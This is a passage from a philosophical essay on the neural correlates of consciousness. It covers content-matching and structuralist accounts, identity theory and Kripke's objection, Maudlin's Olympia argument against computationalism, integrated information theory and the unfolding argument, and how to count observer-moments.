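If the matching-content doctrine is true, then Q.
Q is false.
Therefore the doctrine is false.

Bartlett and McLaughlin contend that Noë and Thompson never offer a Q that makes both premises true. The argument from point of view is an example. If Q is "some neural system represents the page from a point of view", the doctrine does imply it, but it is hard to show that Q is false. As Bartlett and McLaughlin and another commentator, Tim Bayne, pointed out, beliefs and photographs can also represent things from a point of view, and nobody thinks a photograph has experiences. If Q is instead "some neural system experiences the page from a point of view", it is presumably false, since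 it is the woman who sees the page. But the doctrine doesn't imply this Q, because it requires only that the system have the same content as her experience.

In *Sorting Out the Neural Basis of Consciousness*, Noë and Thompson (2004) responded by explaining what kind of viewpoint they meant. When the woman sees the page, she knows in a practical way that it would look different if she moved. They count this knowledge as part of the content of her experience, and neither a photograph nor a belief depends on her movements in this way. They think this is a problem for their opponents, because receptive-field content is too thin to match such an experience, while any content rich enough to match it seems to belong to the whole perceiver and not to a part of the brain.

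The half of the dilemma about thin content is convincing. The half about richer content rests on the difficulty of seeing what else could have that content, which may reflect how little anyone knows about neural codes. A brain has to keep track of the body's movements to control them. If some system in the brain used that record to anticipate how the page would look from elsewhere, it would represent at least part of the dependence that Noë and Thompson describe. Their original article left open whether a richer notion of neural representation, based on large-scale patterns of activity over time, could supply a match with experience.

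Other commentators thought the doctrine was a straw man, because researchers had never meant a match to be so exact. Jakob Hohwy and Chris Frith objected that if a match requires all the same content in the same format, only another photograph can match a photograph. Noë and Thompson called this a fair point but denied that the requirement was theirs. Crick and Koch had written that any information represented in the NCC is also represented in consciousness. In a 1998 rivalry experiment, Frank Tong and colleagues showed a face to one eye and a house to the other. A brain area that responds more to faces was active when people saw the face, and an area that responds more to places was active when they saw the house. Tong's team wrote that the activity reflected the content of each percept.

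Researchers could settle for partial agreement, finding one system that represents the edge, another that represents the background, and so on. Noë and Thompson call this reasonable but disappointing, because everybody already knew that seeing depends on many brain systems, and a list of partial agreements doesn't explain why the systems together would be sufficient for the experience. A defender can reply that science usually proceeds piece by piece, and Noë and Thompson accept this. The two sides still disagree about how close the correspondence must be before it explains anything, and neither gave a figure or a test.

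Chalmers also gave a positive argument for expecting a match. People can generally report what they are conscious of and use it to control what they do. So conscious contents correspond to contents that play this role in the system, and it is reasonable to expect the system to represent them somewhere. Noë and Thompson reply that "available for report" is ambiguous. If it means available to the person, the premise is true, but nothing follows about what any part of the brain represents. If it means available to a part of the brain, such as a global workspace, the conclusion follows, but the premise is an empirical claim that could be false. Cogitate's results for the direction of faces count against that claim, at least for the prefrontal cortex.

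The philosopher John Searle raised a different objection, that the doctrine treats consciousness as if it were made of building blocks, with a separate correlate for each experience. Searle thinks a person must already be conscious to see anything, and that seeing a face modifies a single, existing field of consciousness. If so, face cells could fire in an unconscious brain without any experience of a face, even if their content matched that of such an experience. Noë and Thompson are sympathetic to this view, though they would explain the unity of the field partly by how an animal moves and interacts with its surroundings. A defender of the doctrine could accept Searle's point by treating background consciousness as one of the conditions under which the correlation holds, as Chalmers does with the blood supply. But then a content match could not help establish whether a sleeper or a coma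 patient is conscious, because one would have to know that first.

Dreams are a difficulty for Noë and Thompson's more ambitious idea that experience depends on the body and the surroundings as well as the brain. A dreamer lies still with closed eyes, yet can see a room from a point of view. Noë and Thompson might answer that the dreamer is drawing on skills learned while awake, or that dreaming isn't like seeing. In 2004 they claimed that researchers had assumed the opposite of their idea without argument, but they did not set out to prove the idea itself.

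### The dispute over motion

If any part of the brain has the same content as an experience, area MT is a good candidate. MT, also called V5, is a visual area where many cells respond to movement in a particular direction. The philosopher Ned Block proposed that a certain kind of activity there is the correlate of seeing motion, and he thinks a correlate must match the experience in content. Madary (2013), in *Placing Area MT in Context*, doubts the match but sets out Block's substantial evidence. Activity in MT rises when people watch something move, look at a still picture that implies movement, or have an after-image of motion. Damage to MT can leave a person unable to see motion. Magnetic pulses over the area can make people see moving spots of light, and electrical stimulation there can change a monkey's judgment of which way something is moving.

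In an early rivalry experiment, Logothetis and Schall showed monkeys stripes that moved up in one eye and down in the other. Only 22% of the MT cells they recorded changed their firing with the direction the monkey reported, and half of those fired when the monkey saw the direction the cell did not prefer. Koch suggested that MT might contain two groups of cells, one that represents the stimulus and another that passes on what the animal sees. Maier, Logothetis and Leopold tested this in 2007 with a technique that let them control which of two conflicting images a monkey saw. They found cells whose firing matched the stimulus for some images and the percept for others, and concluded that the same percept can arise from very different patterns of activity. This looks like a laboratory case of what Levy described, in which one psychological observer-moment corresponds to several physical ones.

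In 2008 Cohen and Newsome kept the stimulus the same and changed the task. If a monkey has to decide whether a cloud of dots is moving up or down, a cell that prefers motion towards two o'clock and one that prefers motion towards ten o'clock both support the answer "up". If it has to decide between left and right, the two cells support opposite answers. Cohen and Newsome measured how closely the random fluctuations of such pairs went together from trial to trial, and found that this changed with the task. Madary infers that activity in MT reflects more than motion, which makes it unclear what content the cells have.

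These experiments are good evidence that an MT cell doesn't have one fixed content, such as "upward motion". It is less clear that they rule out a match between neural content and experience. A large group of cells might represent upward motion reliably even if individual cells change their roles. A monkey that is looking for leftward drift may also see the dots a little differently, in which case the neural difference would go with a difference in experience. Madary grants that there is no strong evidence about what the neural variation means for experience, and adds that MT activity could be minimally sufficient for seeing motion without having any content.

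Madary lists four ways to continue the search for correlates without the doctrine:

- stop attributing content to neural states;
- attribute it only to large networks;
- let its vehicles include parts of the body and the surroundings;
- settle for agreement.

Agreement is the most modest of these, but it lacks much of what Chalmers wanted from a match, which was a systematic way to predict experiences that nobody has tested yet.

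### Matching the pattern instead of the items

Supporters of neurophenomenal structuralism hold that experiences and their neural correlates are systematically linked through patterns of similarity. Experiences resemble each other to different degrees. Seeing red, for example, is more like seeing orange than like seeing green. In *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) propose that the neural correlate of a whole range of experiences, such as those of all the colours, must have the same pattern of similarities as the experiences themselves. Individual brain states don't have to match individual experiences.

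Suppose a volunteer rates how alike three colours look, from 0 for completely different to 10 for identical:

| Pair of colours | Similarity rating |
|---|---|
| Red and orange | 8 |
| Orange and green | 4 |
| Red and green | 1 |

Now suppose a researcher records two cells in each of two brain areas while the volunteer looks at the colours. In area A, the cells fire 20 and 5 times a second for red, 17 and 9 times for orange, and 5 and 25 times for green. We can treat the difference between two responses as a distance on a graph with one axis for each cell. The distance between the responses to red and orange is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Area B has the same three responses, but with those for orange and green swapped.

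| Pair of colours | Distance in area A | Distance in area B |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 5 | 25 |
| Orange and green | 20 | 20 |
| Red and green | 25 | 5 |

In area A, colours that look more alike produce more similar responses. In area B, red and green produce the most similar responses, although they look least alike. A classifier could identify the colour equally well from either area, since each responds differently to each of the three colours. But on the structuralist account, only A could be the correlate of colour experience.

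Fink and colleagues require a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves relations, from neural states to experiences. If neural state *a* is closer to *b* than to *c*, then the experience that goes with *a* must be more like the one that goes with *b* than the one that goes with *c*. Several neural states may go with the same experience, so a person can lose some neurons and still see colours as before. But every experience in the range must go with at least one neural state.

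Their example from real brains is a 2009 fMRI study by Brouwer and Heeger. Participants looked at eight colours of equal lightness, spaced evenly around a colour circle. In V4, a visual area beyond V1, the responses to the eight colours also formed a closed loop, with neighbouring colours next to each other. The responses in V1 did not form such a loop, and those in the motion area MT+ were scattered at random. Yet the colours were easier to tell apart from activity in V1 than in V4, much as in the example of areas A and B, where telling the colours apart wasn't enough. Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is the best current candidate for the correlate of colour experience, while V1 probably processes colour at an earlier stage. The V4 loop was imperfect, so the study supports V4 only in comparison with the other areas.

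Most of Noë and Thompson's objections have less force against structuralism. A structuralist only has to claim that the brain states for an edge seen from nearby, from further off and from one side differ from each other in the same ways as the experiences do. This doesn't require any cell to represent an edge as standing out against a background. Noë and Thompson themselves accept mapping features of experience onto features of brain states as a methodological rule, for any aspect of experience that neural processes alone can explain.

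Fink argues in *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* that a structural account is also easier to test. Predicting what someone is conscious of from a brain scan requires a theory of what gives brain states their content, and philosophers don't agree on one. Predicting how experiences differ between people is simpler. For example, two equal circles can look unequal when one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. Schwarzkopf and colleagues predicted the strength of this kind of illusion from the surface area of a person's V1, with stronger illusions in people whose V1 is smaller. Fink notes that this kind of prediction requires more than supervenience, which allows a barely noticeable change in a shade of red to go with an enormous change in the brain. On the structural view, small differences in experience should go with small differences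 in the brain.

According to structuralism, an experience of orange is the one it is because of how it relates to experiences of red, yellow and the other colours. Its supporters embrace the consequence that no neural state is sufficient for the experience in isolation, because it also matters which other states that brain could be in. Fink and colleagues infer that people with red–green colour blindness see all colours differently from other people, not just red and green. On this view, two brains could be firing in the same way at a given moment and still differ in experience, if they differ in which other states they could be in. A physical observer-moment would then have to include the brain's capacity to be in those other states.

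### When structure is not enough

A pattern of similarities among brain responses may match the pattern among experiences in more than one way. Brouwer and Heeger's eight colours formed a perfectly regular ring, which can be turned or flipped to fit another such ring in sixteen ways without changing any of the distances. The distances alone therefore can't show which brain response went with red. The experimenters could tell because they knew which colour was on the screen, but nobody has that information about a sleeper. Kleiner, in *Three Comments in Case of a Structural Turn in Consciousness Science*, points out that mathematical structures often fail to single out their members, so one can use them to describe experience without claiming that they determine it. The problem is less serious for the full range of colours. Kleiner notes that the best available map of perceived colours is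 very uneven and may lack the symmetries that would allow colours to be swapped undetected.

Simple ranges of experience have the opposite problem of matching too many systems. If all that researchers know about hunger is that it differs from feeling full, then almost any part of the brain with two distinct states has the right structure. Fink and colleagues admit this and add that several areas might fit the colour data equally well, which they accept because the definition of an NCC allows for more than one. But a computer that stores colour coordinates also has the structure of colour experience, though it presumably sees nothing. A structural match therefore helps establish what a conscious person is experiencing, but it can't establish that someone is conscious.

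Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, want to exclude accidental matches between neural structures and experiences. They borrow the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like Winston Churchill but doesn't represent him, because nothing connects the two. They argue that a neural structure counts only if later stages of processing can use it and it shapes behaviour in a way that preserves the structure. They reason that researchers learn how experiences resemble each other from reports, so if the neural structure had no effect on people's similarity judgments, the match would be a coincidence.

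This rules out the ant's trail, but it makes the sleeping woman harder to classify. At 2 a.m. she isn't comparing colours or reporting anything. If a pattern in her V4 has the right structure, later stages might be able to use it even though they aren't using it then. Whether the pattern qualifies depends on whether the structure has to be in use or only usable, and Paßler and Doerig describe their requirement both ways.

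## Would a perfect match show that experience and brain state are identical?

Suppose neuroscientists found, for every experience a person can have, a brain state that occurs when and only when the experience does. They could then tell from a recording exactly what the woman in bed sees and hears at 11 p.m. They still wouldn't know whether her seeing the page is that brain state or something else that always accompanies it. The difference matters for counting observer-moments. If the experience and the brain state are identical, counting experiences means counting brain states of a certain kind. If they are distinct, the two counts agree only as long as the correlation holds, and it might fail in a damaged brain or in a machine.

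Kozuch and Kriegel point out in *Correlation, causation, constitution* that several brain systems may match an experience at once, so a match doesn't show which of them is responsible. They think researchers learn more from a mismatch, which rules a system out. In 1983 Semir Zeki recorded from V1 in monkeys while they looked at patches of colour under red light. A tan patch presumably still looked tan to them, as it does to people, but cells that prefer red light fired more. If the correlate of an experience must have the same content as the experience, these cells aren't the correlate of seeing tan. Kozuch and Kriegel suggest eliminating candidates in this way until one is left.

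### What a perfect correlation allows

Even with one candidate left, its relation to the experience could be any of these:

- **Identity.** The experience is the brain state, as Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens.
- **Constitution.** The brain state makes up the experience without being identical to it, as a lump of clay makes up a statue. The lump existed before the sculptor began, and the statue didn't.
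- **Causation.** The brain state produces the experience, which is a further event.
- **Common cause.** Something else produces both, as a fall in air pressure makes a barometer drop and brings on a storm.
- **Lawful connection.** The experience and the brain state have distinct properties, and a basic law of nature ties them together. Chalmers holds a view of this kind.

If the experience is the brain state, or the brain state constitutes it, the state could not exist without the experience, even in a world with different laws of nature. If only a law of nature connects them, the state could exist without the experience in a world where that law did not hold.

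Direct stimulation of the brain would help to rule out a common cause. If an electrode produces the brain state and the experience follows every time, a shared outside cause is unlikely. Identity, constitution and causation are much harder to tell apart, because they probably lead to the same predictions about which experiences go with which brain states. (Kozuch and Kriegel read Chalmers's laws as causal laws, which puts lawful connection under causation.) They therefore compare the three by the general merits of a theory:

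| Merit | Identity | Constitution | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimony: assuming few things | best | depends on what counts as an extra thing | worst |
| Modesty: claiming little | worst | in between | best |
| Unity: treating experience like the rest of nature | good | good | poor |

The causal hypothesis does badly on unity because we think of other large-scale things, such as water, as nothing more than their small parts. Whether unity favours identity or constitution depends on whether water is identical to H₂O or merely constituted by it, which philosophers also dispute. Kozuch and Kriegel have some sympathy with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who argued that merits such as unity are reasons to use a theory but not to believe it. If he is right, a perfect correlation gives us no reason to believe any one of the three hypotheses over the others.

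### The argument for identity

In the 1950s, two philosophers in the English-speaking world made identity a serious option again. One of them, U. T. Place, asked in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* when people conclude that two sets of observations are of the same event. Correlation isn't enough. The height of the tides varies with the phases of the moon, but nobody thinks a record of the tides is a record of the moon's phases. Lightning is also correlated with a motion of electric charges, yet people do say these are one event. Place explained that the moving charges directly account for what an observer sees, because they produce the light that leads people to report a flash. The moon affects tide measurements only by moving the water. By this test, consciousness is a brain process if brain processes explain what people report when they describe their experiences.

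Passing Place's test would not be enough to show that experiences are brain processes, though he hoped it would be. Epiphenomenalists, who think that brain processes cause experiences and that experiences cause nothing, also expect brain processes to explain every report.

Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, accepted that no conceivable experiment could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism. He compared this to the choice between ordinary geology and the view of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist, who held that God created the earth about 4000 BC complete with fossils and eroded cliffs. No evidence can refute Gosse's view, but it leaves millions of facts about fossils unexplained. Smart thought epiphenomenalism had the same fault. It requires many basic laws that connect experiences to arrangements of billions of neurons, while every other basic law we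 know of connects simple things. Herbert Feigl had called the experiences at the end of such laws "nomological danglers", because nothing further depends on them. Smart found them unbelievable, and admitted that this was "largely a confession of faith".

The argument from simplicity works only if no good argument shows that experiences are something extra, because a theory gains nothing by leaving out something that exists. Smart therefore spends most of his paper answering objections.

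The identity of water and H₂O, which philosophers often use as their model, came out of a contest between rival chemical theories, one based on phlogiston and the other on oxygen, as Pauen (2021) points out in *Why NCC research is not theory-neutral*. That history was messier than finding a correlation and then appealing to simplicity. Pauen argues that the search for neural correlates can't be neutral between theories either, and that theory and data will change each other as they did in chemistry. If so, a finished list of correlates would come with a much better theory than today's, and that theory might favour identity for reasons nobody can yet give.

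### Properties that only one of them seems to have

By Leibniz's law, if A and B are the same thing, they share all their properties. So if an experience has even one property that its brain state lacks, the two are not identical.

Colour is the obvious candidate for a property that experiences have and brain states lack. Someone who stares at a bright light and looks away may see a yellowish-orange after-image, but a surgeon looking into their brain would find nothing yellowish-orange. Smart replied that the brain process is identical to the experience of having the after-image, and this experience isn't orange either. Place used the term "phenomenological fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that people who describe how things look to them are describing objects on an inner screen. According to Place, they are saying that their experience is of the kind they normally have when they look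 at, for example, an orange patch of light.

Other objections rely on what people know or can sensibly say. A peasant who has never heard of neurons can describe an ache, so it may seem that the ache can't be a process in neurons. Smart replied that people can talk about lightning without knowing anything about electricity. Leibniz's law doesn't apply to what somebody knows about a thing under one name but not under another. Calling an experience circular or fast also sounds absurd, but Smart thought this showed only that nobody had yet needed to talk that way.

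Smart was least confident in his answer to an objection from the philosopher Max Black. The Morning Star and the Evening Star are one planet, which people picked out by two properties, its visibility in the morning and its visibility in the evening. If a pain and a brain process are one event, people must likewise pick it out by two properties, and the one by which they pick it out as a pain doesn't seem to be physical. Smart answered that reports of experience are "topic-neutral", meaning that they leave open what kind of thing they are about. A man who reports an orange after-image means that something is going on in him like what goes on when he really sees an orange. In the same way, "someone is in the room" can be true of a doctor even if the speaker has never heard of doctors. This answer works only if people can notice that two experiences are alike without knowing in what respect,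 and Smart wasn't certain that they can.

### Could the brain state have existed without the pain?

The philosopher Saul Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, argued from a different kind of property, namely what could have been true of a thing. He used the philosophers' stock example, the claim that pain is the stimulation of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. Kripke admitted to knowing almost nothing about C-fibres, but any other physical state would do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

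1. "Pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" are rigid designators, words that pick out the same thing in every possible situation in which they pick out anything.
2. If two rigid designators name one thing, they name one thing in every possible situation, so a true identity between them could not have been false.
3. It seems possible for C-fibre stimulation to occur without pain, and for pain to occur without it.
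4. Unless somebody can show that this appearance is an illusion, pain is not C-fibre stimulation.

A defender of identity can't reply that the identity just happens to hold, as Benjamin Franklin just happened to invent bifocals. Franklin could have existed without inventing them. If a brain state were a pain in the same way, the very pain someone is feeling now could have existed without being a pain. Kripke thought this absurd, and the point counts against topic-neutral accounts such as Smart's, on which some contingent feature of a brain state makes it a pain.

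Step 3 may still be an illusion, because some appearances of this kind are. Heat is the motion of molecules, yet it seems that heat might have turned out to be something else. Kripke's explanation is that we confuse heat with the sensation of heat. Something other than molecular motion could have caused that sensation, and molecular motion could have failed to cause it. This explanation doesn't work for pain, because pain is the same thing as the sensation of pain, so anything that feels like pain is pain.

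Kripke also put this as a story about God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to set the molecules moving. For people to feel the heat, God must also create beings with the right sensations. To create C-fibre stimulation, God only has to create beings with working C-fibres. Getting them to feel it as pain, and not as a tickle or as nothing at all, seems to take further work. If it does, pain and C-fibre stimulation are not identical.

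The best-known physicalist reply to Kripke's argument against type identity comes from a footnote by Thomas Nagel, which Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin later developed. On this view, people imagine a pain by putting themselves in a state a little like pain, and they imagine a brain state by picturing what they would see if they looked at it. Because people can do either without the other, the pain and the brain state would seem separable even if they were identical. Hill (1997), in *Imaginability, Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem*, called this reply fully satisfactory.

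Doggett and Stoljar reject this reply in *Does Nagel's Footnote Eleven Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* One version of it is that nobody can combine the two kinds of imagining in a single act. They object that people can easily imagine the touch and the look of a lemon together, so it is unclear why picturing a brain and imagining a feeling shouldn't combine as well. If they couldn't, people would also be unable to imagine the world as it is, with both brains and feelings. The reply also doesn't cover zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to us that have no experience. Imagining a zombie doesn't require calling up any feeling in oneself, just as imagining being blind doesn't require picturing darkness. Doggett and Stoljar also reject Hill and McLaughlin's own version, though it is less exposed to these objections because Hill and McLaughlin allow that the two kinds of imagining combine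 and deny only that the result is a reliable guide to what is possible.

A physicalist can also grant that zombies seem possible and argue that other evidence outweighs the appearance. For example, if every movement of a hand has a sufficient physical cause, a pain that isn't physical adds nothing to what causes the hand to pull away from a stove. Kripke's argument puts the burden on the physicalist, but Kripke himself said that it was not a proof. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, in which 36.5% accepted or leaned towards the view that zombies are conceivable but not possible, which is roughly what such a physicalist needs. Another 24.4% thought zombies were possible, and 16.4% thought they were inconceivable. In the same survey, 51.9% favoured physicalism and 32.1% rejected it.

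### One experience, several kinds of brain state

In 1967, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that humans and octopuses both feel pain although their nervous systems are very different. If they do, pain can't be identical to the brain state humans have when they feel it, because octopuses feel pain without being in that state. Hill (2019), in *Mind, identity theory of*, explains that the relation between experiences and brain states would then be one–many, but identifying types of experience with types of brain state requires a one–one relation. He considers the question open.

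Kozuch and Kriegel distinguish multiple realisation, in which different physical states actually accompany the same kind of experience, from multiple realisability, which requires only that they could. Other philosophers have challenged Putnam's evidence for multiple realisation, arguing partly that nobody knows whether an octopus's pain feels like ours. People may also be describing pain broadly and the brain in great detail, which would guarantee a mismatch. If both were described in equal detail, the octopus and the human might differ in their pain as well as their brain states. The same reply applies to the rivalry experiments in which one percept went with different firing patterns in MT. Many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature, and the firing pattern may likewise be too detailed a description of whatever corresponds to the percept.

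Multiple realisability is harder to dismiss. If identities hold necessarily, as Kripke argued, the mere possibility of a creature that feels pain without our kind of brain state refutes the claim that pain and that brain state are the same type. Physicalists can retreat by restricting the identity to a species, as physicists identify temperature with the average kinetic energy of molecules in a gas but not in a vacuum. They can also accept token identity, the view that each particular pain is some particular physical event, without claiming that all pains are events of one physical type. Kripke thought token identity would face similar problems about what is possible. Token identity also helps less with counting observer-moments, because it implies that the woman's experience at 11 p.m. was some event in her brain but provides no rule for finding experiences in a brain unlike hers.

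Many philosophers responded to Putnam by replacing the identity relation with constitution. Others changed the physical side of the relation, looking for something that different kinds of brains could share.

### Is it the activity or the computation?

In most experiments on neural correlates, the brain state is a pattern of neural activity. Computationalists think that what matters for consciousness is the computation the brain carries out, which a different machine could also carry out. Klein (2019) defines computationalism as the thesis that being the right kind of computer is enough to be conscious.

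Tim Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) uses a machine made of water tanks to argue that activity and computation can vary independently. The argument starts with an ordinary machine called Klara, which runs a program on a row of tanks, where a full tank stands for 1 and an empty tank for 0. At each step Klara checks whether a tank is full, follows a rule that depends on the result, fills or empties the tank, and moves to another. The argument assumes that running this program on a particular input, τ, is enough for some conscious experience.

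Now suppose an engineer works out in advance everything Klara would do on input τ and builds a second machine, Olympia. Its tanks are lined up in the order Klara would visit them, and where Klara would visit a tank more than once, pipes connect the positions that represent it. A hose moves down the line, filling the empty tanks and knocking the stoppers out of the full ones. The tanks go through the same changes they would have gone through in Klara, but Olympia follows no rules, because the hose would move the same way whatever was in the tanks.

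Most computationalists would say that Olympia isn't running the program, because a machine that runs a program must be able to respond correctly to other inputs. *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* calls this ability counterfactual sensitivity. We can restore it by placing a copy of Klara beside each step, ready to take over if a tank isn't in the state that τ would have produced. With the copies in place, Olympia runs the program and should be conscious, even though the copies do nothing on input τ and everything in the run happens as before. If rust jams the idle copies, Olympia stops running the program and the experience should vanish, again with no change in what happens.

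*Conscious Computations* describes the resulting conflict between the claims that consciousness requires a non-trivial computation, that running the right program is enough for consciousness, and that two systems with the same physical activity have the same conscious states. Maudlin concluded that a computational theory of consciousness can't be right if consciousness depends on physical activity. According to *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, a post to the everything-list, list member Bruno Marchal independently found a similar argument in 1988. Marchal kept the computational theory and rejected the dependence on physical activity. On his view, observer-moments belong to computations, not to the matter that carries them out.

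One reply is that Olympia never computes anything on τ. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that in a real computation the input must be an active cause of what the machine does, and Olympia's hose moves regardless of the input. This reply less clearly answers the version with the idle copies. Something there checks each tank against τ, so the input does have an effect, though only that the copies stay idle.

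The computationalist can also reject the claim that equal activity means equal consciousness. The idle copies' readiness is a physical fact about the machine, just as a fire alarm's readiness is a physical fact about a building on a day without fires. Consciousness could then depend on the machine's physical state, including its inactive parts. It is strange that a rusty part nobody needed could determine whether there is an experience. But dropping the requirement of counterfactual sensitivity also creates a problem. Klein relates Maudlin's argument to "exploding implementation" arguments, which purport to show that any sufficiently complex object runs every program if running a program only requires passing through a suitable series of states.

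While the woman reads the word "rain", brain cells that would have fired for "train" stay quiet. These cells can be left out of the physical observer-moment if her experience is identical to her brain activity, but they belong to it if her experience is identical to a computation, because the computation is defined partly by what they would have done if the word had been "train".

### Causal structure

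Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) include the idle cells for a different reason. They identify an experience with a cause–effect structure, not with the neurons' activity or function.

*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) describes how to specify this structure for a system of units, such as neurons, in its current state. The first step is to work out what the state of each subset of units implies about the system's previous and next states. A subset counts as a causal distinction if, as a whole, it specifies a cause and an effect that its parts don't specify separately. Distinctions are linked by causal relations where their causes and effects overlap. The distinctions and relations together make up the Φ-structure. Grasso and colleagues conjecture that every feature of an experience corresponds one-to-one to a feature of the Φ-structure.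 On this account, the total amount of integrated information gives the amount of consciousness, and the way the structure is put together gives the content of the experience.

Their simplest example is the feeling that a visual scene is spread out in space. In a grid where neighbouring cells affect each other in both directions, a group of cells can have its cause and its effect in those same cells. They match such a group to a "spot", a region of the visual field that stays where it is. Larger spots include smaller ones, and neighbouring spots overlap, as regions of the visual field do. In a chain whose connections run one way, a group has its cause and its effect in different cells. They match this to the feeling of time passing from now into the past.

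On this account, the feeling of time passing is part of the content of a single experience, which is the shortest snapshot there is. Noë and Thompson, by contrast, think that seeing is an activity that takes time. IIT would give observer-moments a natural length, whereas Bostrom asked only that they be equally long.

Unlike the structuralists, Grasso and colleagues hold that an experience feels the way it does because of its own internal structure, whatever other experiences the person could have. Different materials could in principle have the same causal structure, so an octopus's pain is no objection to the theory. One can still ask Kripke's question of why a cause–effect structure couldn't exist without being felt. Like Smart, Grasso and colleagues answer that the identity gives the best explanation.

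### Why silent neurons count

A neuron's silence can make a difference to other neurons, provided that the neuron could have fired. Suppose that neuron C fires if, and only if, A or B has just fired, and that A and B each independently have a ½ chance of firing. C stays silent only if both of them do, so its chance of silence is ½ × ½ = ¼. If A and B are silent, that chance rises to 1. If a drug makes A and B unable to fire, all three neurons are still silent, but C's silence was already certain, so the state of A and B no longer makes any difference to it.

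All three neurons are silent in both cases, but the causal structure differs. IIT implies that a healthy cortex could be almost entirely quiet and still support an experience, because its silent cells are ready to fire. If a drug blocked those cells, the experience would change or disappear, although a recording might look the same. Grasso and colleagues suggest that this may apply to the experience of pure extendedness that some people report in deep meditation. If they are right, a record of which neurons fired at a given moment wouldn't be enough to determine whether the person was having an experience. On this view, a meditator whose cells are resting could have an experience that would be impossible for a patient whose cells can no longer fire.

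Grasso and colleagues use IIT to predict that changing the causal structure should change the experience, even when activity and behaviour stay comparable. A failure to find this would count against the theory. For example, changes in how neurons are connected should alter how fast time seems to pass, independently of the neurons' activity. One test, on distortions of space around the blind spot, is already under way. Researchers can't yet calculate the Φ-structure of anything like a brain, because the computation is far too large, so such tests rely on rough predictions about which changes should matter.

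The prediction is also hard to test, because an experimenter learns that an experience has changed from what the person reports, and a report is behaviour. If behaviour stayed the same in every respect, nobody could detect the change.

### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog turned this difficulty into an argument against IIT and any other theory that identifies consciousness with causal structure. It relies on the fact that two networks can give the same outputs even though only one has feedback. For example, a single unit can track whether a light has flashed an odd or an even number of times if its output feeds back into it, so that it flips at each flash and otherwise keeps its state. If the circuit has to work for only three time steps, a row of three units can replace that unit. Each combines its neighbour's state with the input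 at one step and passes on the result. Both circuits give the same answer to every sequence of flashes, but no unit in the row affects itself, even indirectly, because all the signals run forwards.

Engineers can in principle "unfold" any network with feedback into one whose signals run only forwards and that behaves the same way for a limited time, though the new network may need vastly more units. According to IIT, such a network has no integrated information as a whole. IIT therefore implies that an unfolded replica of the woman's brain would answer every question about the page and the rain as she does, but would have no experience.

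Doerig and colleagues then pose a dilemma. Researchers learn what people experience from their reports and other behaviour, so no experiment based on these can distinguish the brain from the replica. If the replica's reports are as trustworthy as the woman's, IIT is false. If researchers dismiss the replica's reports because IIT implies that it isn't conscious, they are using the theory to choose the evidence, and nothing the replica does could count against the theory.

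Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied in 2020 that the argument assumes too narrow a view of evidence. Researchers start with people, including themselves, whom they already take to be conscious. They can compare experiences with the anatomy of the brain, its activity and the effects of damage, then extend the best theory to systems that can't be tested directly. Physicists do the same when they use a theory tested elsewhere to describe the inside of a black hole. If only inputs and outputs counted as evidence, the argument would also rule out theories that tie consciousness to the biology of neurons, and would come close to assuming that only function matters.

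The reply is convincing about people, because IIT makes risky predictions about human brains and the blind-spot experiment could produce evidence against the theory. The reply does less to settle the case of the replica. Altering the connections in a human brain usually also alters what the brain can do, so a successful prediction may support a theory based on function as much as one based on causal structure. Someone who accepts IIT would count no observer-moments in the replica while it described the page and the rain, but a computationalist might count as many as in the woman.

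## When do two observer-moments count as the same?

Even if people agreed about which systems have experiences, they would need a rule for when two observer-moments are the same before they could count them. Levy's two kinds of observer-moment suggest a physical rule and a psychological one. The two rules give different counts when the brain of the woman in bed changes too slightly for her to notice. They may also give different counts for a copy of her brain in another room, and for a single experience that lasts for a while.

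### Differences too small to notice

Two observer-moments are subjectively indistinguishable if their subjects have no way to tell which moment is theirs. In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom doesn't count pointing to a moment as "this one" as a way to tell, since the subject of the other moment could do the same. Two moments can be indistinguishable even if the subjects' brain states differ, as long as the difference is imperceptible to them.

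Imperceptible differences cause trouble because they add up. Suppose the shade of grey that the woman sees on the page depends on how fast one group of cells fires, and that she notices a difference only between rates at least 2 spikes per second apart. Her brain can be in any of three states:

| | 10 spikes | 11 spikes | 12 spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 spikes | same | same | different |
| 11 spikes | same | same | same |
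| 12 spikes | different | same | same |

She can't tell 10 from 11 or 11 from 12, but she can tell 10 from 12. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between *a* and *b* and between *b* and *c*, it also holds between *a* and *c*. "Is older than" is transitive, but "looks the same to her as" isn't in this example.

Levy's psychological observer-moments are sets of states that the observer can't tell apart by any subjective test, so the example produces two overlapping sets, {10, 11} and {11, 12}. Suppose that during one evening her brain spends 100 physical moments in each state. Each set then contains 200 physical moments, so their measures add up to 400, although only 300 physical moments took place. Merging the sets would correct the total, but it would put 10 and 12 in the same psychological moment even though she can tell them apart. If the chain continued in steps of 1 up to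 60, merging would make seeing a white page and seeing a nearly black one the same psychological moment.

Bostrom's definition has a related problem. A proof in the same chapter treats indistinguishable moments as having the same total evidence. Having the same evidence is transitive, so if 10 has the same evidence as 11, and 11 the same as 12, then 10 has the same evidence as 12, and she shouldn't be able to tell them apart. Either one of the imperceptible steps changes her evidence without her noticing, or indistinguishable moments don't always have the same evidence.

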